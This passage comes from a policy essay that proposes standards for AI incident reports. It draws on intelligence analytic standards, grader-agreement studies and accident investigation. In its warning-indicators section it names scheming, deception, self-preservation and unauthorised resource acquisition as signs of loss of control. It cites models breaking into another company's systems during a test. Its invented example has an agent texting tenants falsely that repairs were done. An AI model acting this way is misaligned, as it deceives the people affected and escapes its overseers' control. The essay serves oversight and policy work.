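|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI and OECD formats | Link to supporting material | Compulsory choice from a list | No field | No field |
| EU Article 73 | Left to guidance | A causal link, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, triggers the duty | No scale | An incomplete first report, then a complete one |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Material on the model's involvement | Chain of events and root cause | No scale | Regular updates and a final report |
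| California's SB 53 | No separate item | Reasons the incident qualifies | No item | Optional amendment |

"Reasonable likelihood" is the closest any of these rules comes to ICD 203's scale, but the Act assigns it no probability. One company might report an incident when it sees a 30 per cent chance that its system was responsible, while another might wait until the chance passes 50 per cent. Regulators would then receive different numbers of reports from two equally safe companies.

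### First notices and later accounts

Most of these rules allow staged reporting, in which a company sends a quick first notice and a fuller account later. Article 73 gives providers at most 15 days after they learn of a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code has companies update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them. Under SB 53, a developer "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, so a company that learns its first account was wrong can leave it uncorrected.

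The investigation of the Uber crash in Tempe shows how to word a first report. In its preliminary report of May 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote that the car's safety driver said she had been monitoring the self-driving system and had not used her phones before the crash. The final report, in November 2019, found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The preliminary report remained accurate because it attributed the account to her and did not present it as a finding.

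An AI company could divide its reports in a similar way:

1. **First notice, within a day or two.** List observations, where they came from and what nobody has checked. Give a likelihood only if readers need one to decide what to do, such as whether to switch a product off. Confidence will usually be low, so name the missing evidence.
2. **Update, within about a month.** State the main judgment with its likelihood and confidence, and assess the strongest rival explanation.
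3. **Final account.** Answer the open questions or explain why nobody can answer them.

Each version of a report should keep the earlier estimates visible and explain any change. ODNI has analysts say when they are covering a topic for the first time, and warns them not to use boilerplate to explain why a judgment has changed. The explanation should give the specific reason, such as "The likelihood fell because the victim's server records show a login by an employee," rather than a stock line like "We have updated our assessment in light of new information."

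As evidence comes in, likelihood can rise or fall, but confidence should usually rise. Confidence can still fall, for instance if an important witness turns out to have lied. A compulsory choice of cause, like ETSI's, is awkward in a first notice because it forces an early guess that others may repeat.

### How intelligence agencies check their work

ICD 203 requires every US intelligence agency to review its own products against the standards, and ODNI also reviews products from all the agencies. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes ODNI's review. ODNI takes a random sample of products each year. Two graders separately score each product from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard, then agree on a joint score, which a third person checks. ODNI reports the findings to Congress.

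The Defense Intelligence Agency does something similar every six months. The graders come from a different division than the product's authors, and the agency reports scores in aggregate so that nobody uses them to rank individual analysts. Such programmes can easily fade. When Riehle took charge of counterintelligence analysis at the Defense Department in 2011, he found a review process that produced little usable data. He helped revive the process, but it did not last long after he left.

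Reviewers can check reports against the standards before publication. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) describes how editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labelled each correction with the standard it served. They did this at first to measure what editing contributed, then realised that analysts might accept a correction more readily if they could see the reason for it.

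ODNI's analytic ombuds hears complaints about bias and poor tradecraft, and is a senior executive with no other post at ODNI. Analysts at other agencies normally use their own agency's procedures first, but can go straight to the ombuds if they think those procedures won't keep their complaint confidential. The ombuds can counsel them, arbitrate, recommend changes or open an inquiry.

### Who could do this for AI reports

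An AI company could copy the internal review fairly cheaply by having staff from another team grade a random sample of incident reports, including some it never published. It could also appoint an ombuds for its threat analysts, who might otherwise have nobody to tell if a manager changed "suspected" to "confirmed" before a launch. The ombuds shouldn't report to the communications or sales department. Even so, company employees can't give outsiders the same assurance as an independent reviewer.

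The EU's AI Office is one candidate for that outside role, since it already receives reports from model providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on incidents in November. But the Office also enforces the Act, and companies may write more defensively if their grader can help fine them. It might be better for the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts, or a university, to grade the reasoning and publish only combined results.

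Editors of incident databases could review one another's records. For example, editors of the AI Incident Database might grade 15 records from another public database each quarter and send 15 of their own to be graded.

### Whether raters agree

These reviews would be of little use if scores depended mainly on who did the grading. Researchers have tested how closely graders agree when they use ODNI's own rating scale. They measured agreement with the **intraclass correlation**, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly call a value below 0.40 poor and one above 0.75 excellent.

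In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people with experience of marking essays score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters first had two hours of training, in which they scored sample reports and discussed their differences.

| Number of raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

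With one rater, only a little over a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between the reports, so a single reviewer's score is a poor basis for praising or criticising a company. Dropping the standard on visual information, which raters found hard to apply, raised agreement among three raters to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) suggests that training helps raters agree. Agreement was 0.29 among groups of three students who had only read the scale. In a second experiment, different students first spent 45 minutes scoring a sample report together, and their agreement was 0.61.

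That comparison probably overstates the benefit. The second experiment used the 13 reports that had produced the least agreement in the first, and agreement that is unusually low by chance tends to rise when measured again. Students who trained together also graded the same report, so they may have learned their group's habits more than the scale. The samples were small too, and the confidence interval for the higher figure ran from below zero to 0.89.

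Neither paper tested ODNI's staff or real intelligence reports. Professional graders have more practice and discuss their scores, which could improve agreement, but their material is also harder. Agreement on AI incident reports would need to be tested separately.

### Whether high scores mean good analysis

Graders can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. Some raters in *Better Together* complained of box-ticking. One "felt it rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another noticed that a report could score lower for explaining a probability badly than for not explaining it, which encourages analysts to leave explanations out.

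Van Gelder, a member of the research group behind both papers, goes further in criticizing the rating scale. He argues that the standards on alternatives and on logical argument overlap, since choosing the best explanation means comparing it with others. Adding up the scores is risky because a report with terrible logic could make up the points on other standards. Multiplying them would be worse, because a report could score zero overall for lacking a chart.

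Van Gelder suggests starting each report with full marks and subtracting points for specific problems. An experienced reviewer could then go straight to the weak points instead of confirming that every good quality is present. This would suit incident reports, where a reviewer can often quickly find the main problem, such as an attribution with no stated basis.

The evidence that the standards have improved intelligence is thin. Bishop writes that graders' scores have risen steadily, but he cites an article from 2011. Robert Cardillo also saw steady improvement at the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Riehle, and Cardillo (2010) credited the standards with forcing a change in the culture of analysis. But Cardillo was in charge of analysis at the agency, so he was not a neutral judge.

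John Gentry, a critic of the reforms, interviewed intelligence officials for a 2015 article. According to Marcoci and colleagues' summary, the officials generally thought well of the standards, and younger analysts were the most enthusiastic. This suggests that the standards were popular, but it doesn't show whether analysts became more accurate.

Higher scores don't show that analysis has become more accurate, because ODNI's graders leave out the standard on accuracy, which is too hard to judge. Scores may also have risen because analysts learned what graders look for. Bishop concludes only that the standards raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling".

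Checking the accuracy of reports afterwards doesn't reveal what they left out. Riehle describes a British review of 36 assessments of communist intentions written between 1947 and 1951. The reviewers judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". But the committee that wrote the assessments had missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin and North Korea's invasion of South Korea. A review of published AI reports would likewise miss incidents that a company never reported.

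### Accident investigation

Some people might prefer to model AI incident reports on air-crash reports rather than intelligence reports. The purpose of an air-crash report is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Under international aviation rules, the final report puts factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations in separate sections, so readers who reject the conclusions can still use the facts.

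This layout achieves much of what ICD 203's third standard is meant to do, and it is easier to see than phrases such as "we assess" scattered through a narrative. The NTSB's independence is a bigger advantage, because its investigators can demand evidence from a manufacturer, while outside researchers usually see only what an AI company agrees to share. In July 2026, METR proposed independent investigations of the worst AI incidents, which would bring AI closer to this model.

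But accident investigation is too slow and expensive for most incidents. The Tempe investigation took 20 months, and an AI company might replace its model several times in that period. NTSB reports also include a "probable cause" with no estimate of how probable it is, so ICD 203's rules on likelihood would still be useful. For all but the most serious cases, a company could adopt only the separate sections.

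### Indications and warning

Incident reports explain past events, but a government may also want to know whether something worse is coming. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applied a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats such as invasions. Analysts decide in advance which signs would point to trouble, called **indicators**, then look for evidence that any have appeared, called **indications**.

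The Institute proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It combines them with a scale of warning levels.

| Level | What analysts have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
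| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrective measures don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

Deciding in advance what to look for makes bad news harder to explain away. A shared scale also lets executives and officials plan a response to each level before they need it.

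However, several of the indicators, such as deception, are difficult to judge. An indicator such as "the agent used a password that nobody gave it" would be easier to apply. The Institute also writes that all seven have appeared in experiments, research and real use, which would already put each at level 2 or higher.

The break-in at Hugging Face five months later is hard to assign to a level. OpenAI's models were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they entered another company's real systems. Levels 2 to 4 also depend on how many incidents people find, so better reporting alone could raise the warning level.

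Indications and warning therefore works best alongside incident reports. Analysts need well-sourced reports to know which signs have appeared, and investigators can use the method to learn what to look for.

### Cost, delay and legal risk

Small databases don't have enough staff time to review every record. The raters in *Better Together* took about half an hour per report. At that pace, three raters would need around 220 hours to grade the 148 records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. They could grade a random sample of 15 in less than 25 hours. The database's editors would also need extra time to write each record, so they could reasonably add a confidence level only to the most serious or disputed ones.

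The objection that these standards would delay reporting is weaker if reports come in stages. Any company with time to write a press release can add a sentence on what it doesn't yet know.

The legal risk is harder to dismiss. If a company writes that its model "very likely" caused an injury, the victim's lawyer will quote it. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company dealing with regulators, but it doesn't stop a private plaintiff from using the report as evidence.

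American accident law offers a partial solution. Courts can't admit the NTSB's reports on probable cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they can admit its investigators' factual reports. Lawmakers could give similar protection to the analysis in an AI incident report while leaving the facts available to victims. The case for protection is weaker when the company writes the report, because it could try to hide damaging facts in the analysis section. A regulator would have to check how the company separated facts from analysis.

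No form can prevent box-ticking altogether, but requiring a reason for each confidence level helps, because someone can enter "high" without thinking. Keeping the form short should help too.

### A minimal set of fields

Nine fields would cover the essentials of a report. In an invented example, Wexcombe Homes, a landlord, uses an AI agent to manage repairs. On 3 February, 340 open repair requests disappeared from its list overnight.

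| Field | First notice, 4 February | Update, 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| **Author and interests** | Wexcombe, which may owe tenants compensation | Wexcombe, which now faces claims from 12 tenants |
| **What sources observed** | The repairs database marked 340 requests "complete" between 02:10 and 02:14. The agent then texted the tenants that their repairs were done. | The same, and a clean-up script ran on Wexcombe's server at 02:10. |
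| **Sources and their limits** | Wexcombe's database and text messages from tenants. Nobody has seen the agent's logs. | Also the server records and the developer's agent logs, but only for 2 and 3 February |
| **Harm** | At least 12 households spent a night without heating. | 41 households went without heating for one to three days. |
| **Main judgment and likelihood** | The agent likely (55–80%) caused the closures. | The agent very unlikely (5–20%) caused the closures. It did send the false messages. |
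| **Confidence and reason** | Low, because the judgment rests on timing and on the agent's permission to close requests | Moderate, because two independent records point to the script, but nobody knows who wrote it |
| **Strongest rival explanation** | An employee or ordinary software closed the requests. | The agent wrote the script in January. |
| **Evidence that would change the judgment** | Agent logs with no command to close requests | January logs that show the agent creating the script |
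| **Change since the last version** | First report | The likelihood fell because the agent's logs contain no closing command and the server records show that the script ran. |

The incident still involves AI after the update, because the agent's false messages may have discouraged tenants from complaining. But a regulator who read only the first notice might have blamed the agent for the closures as well. Companies that use ETSI's format could start recording these details now, since the format's last field accepts any additional information.
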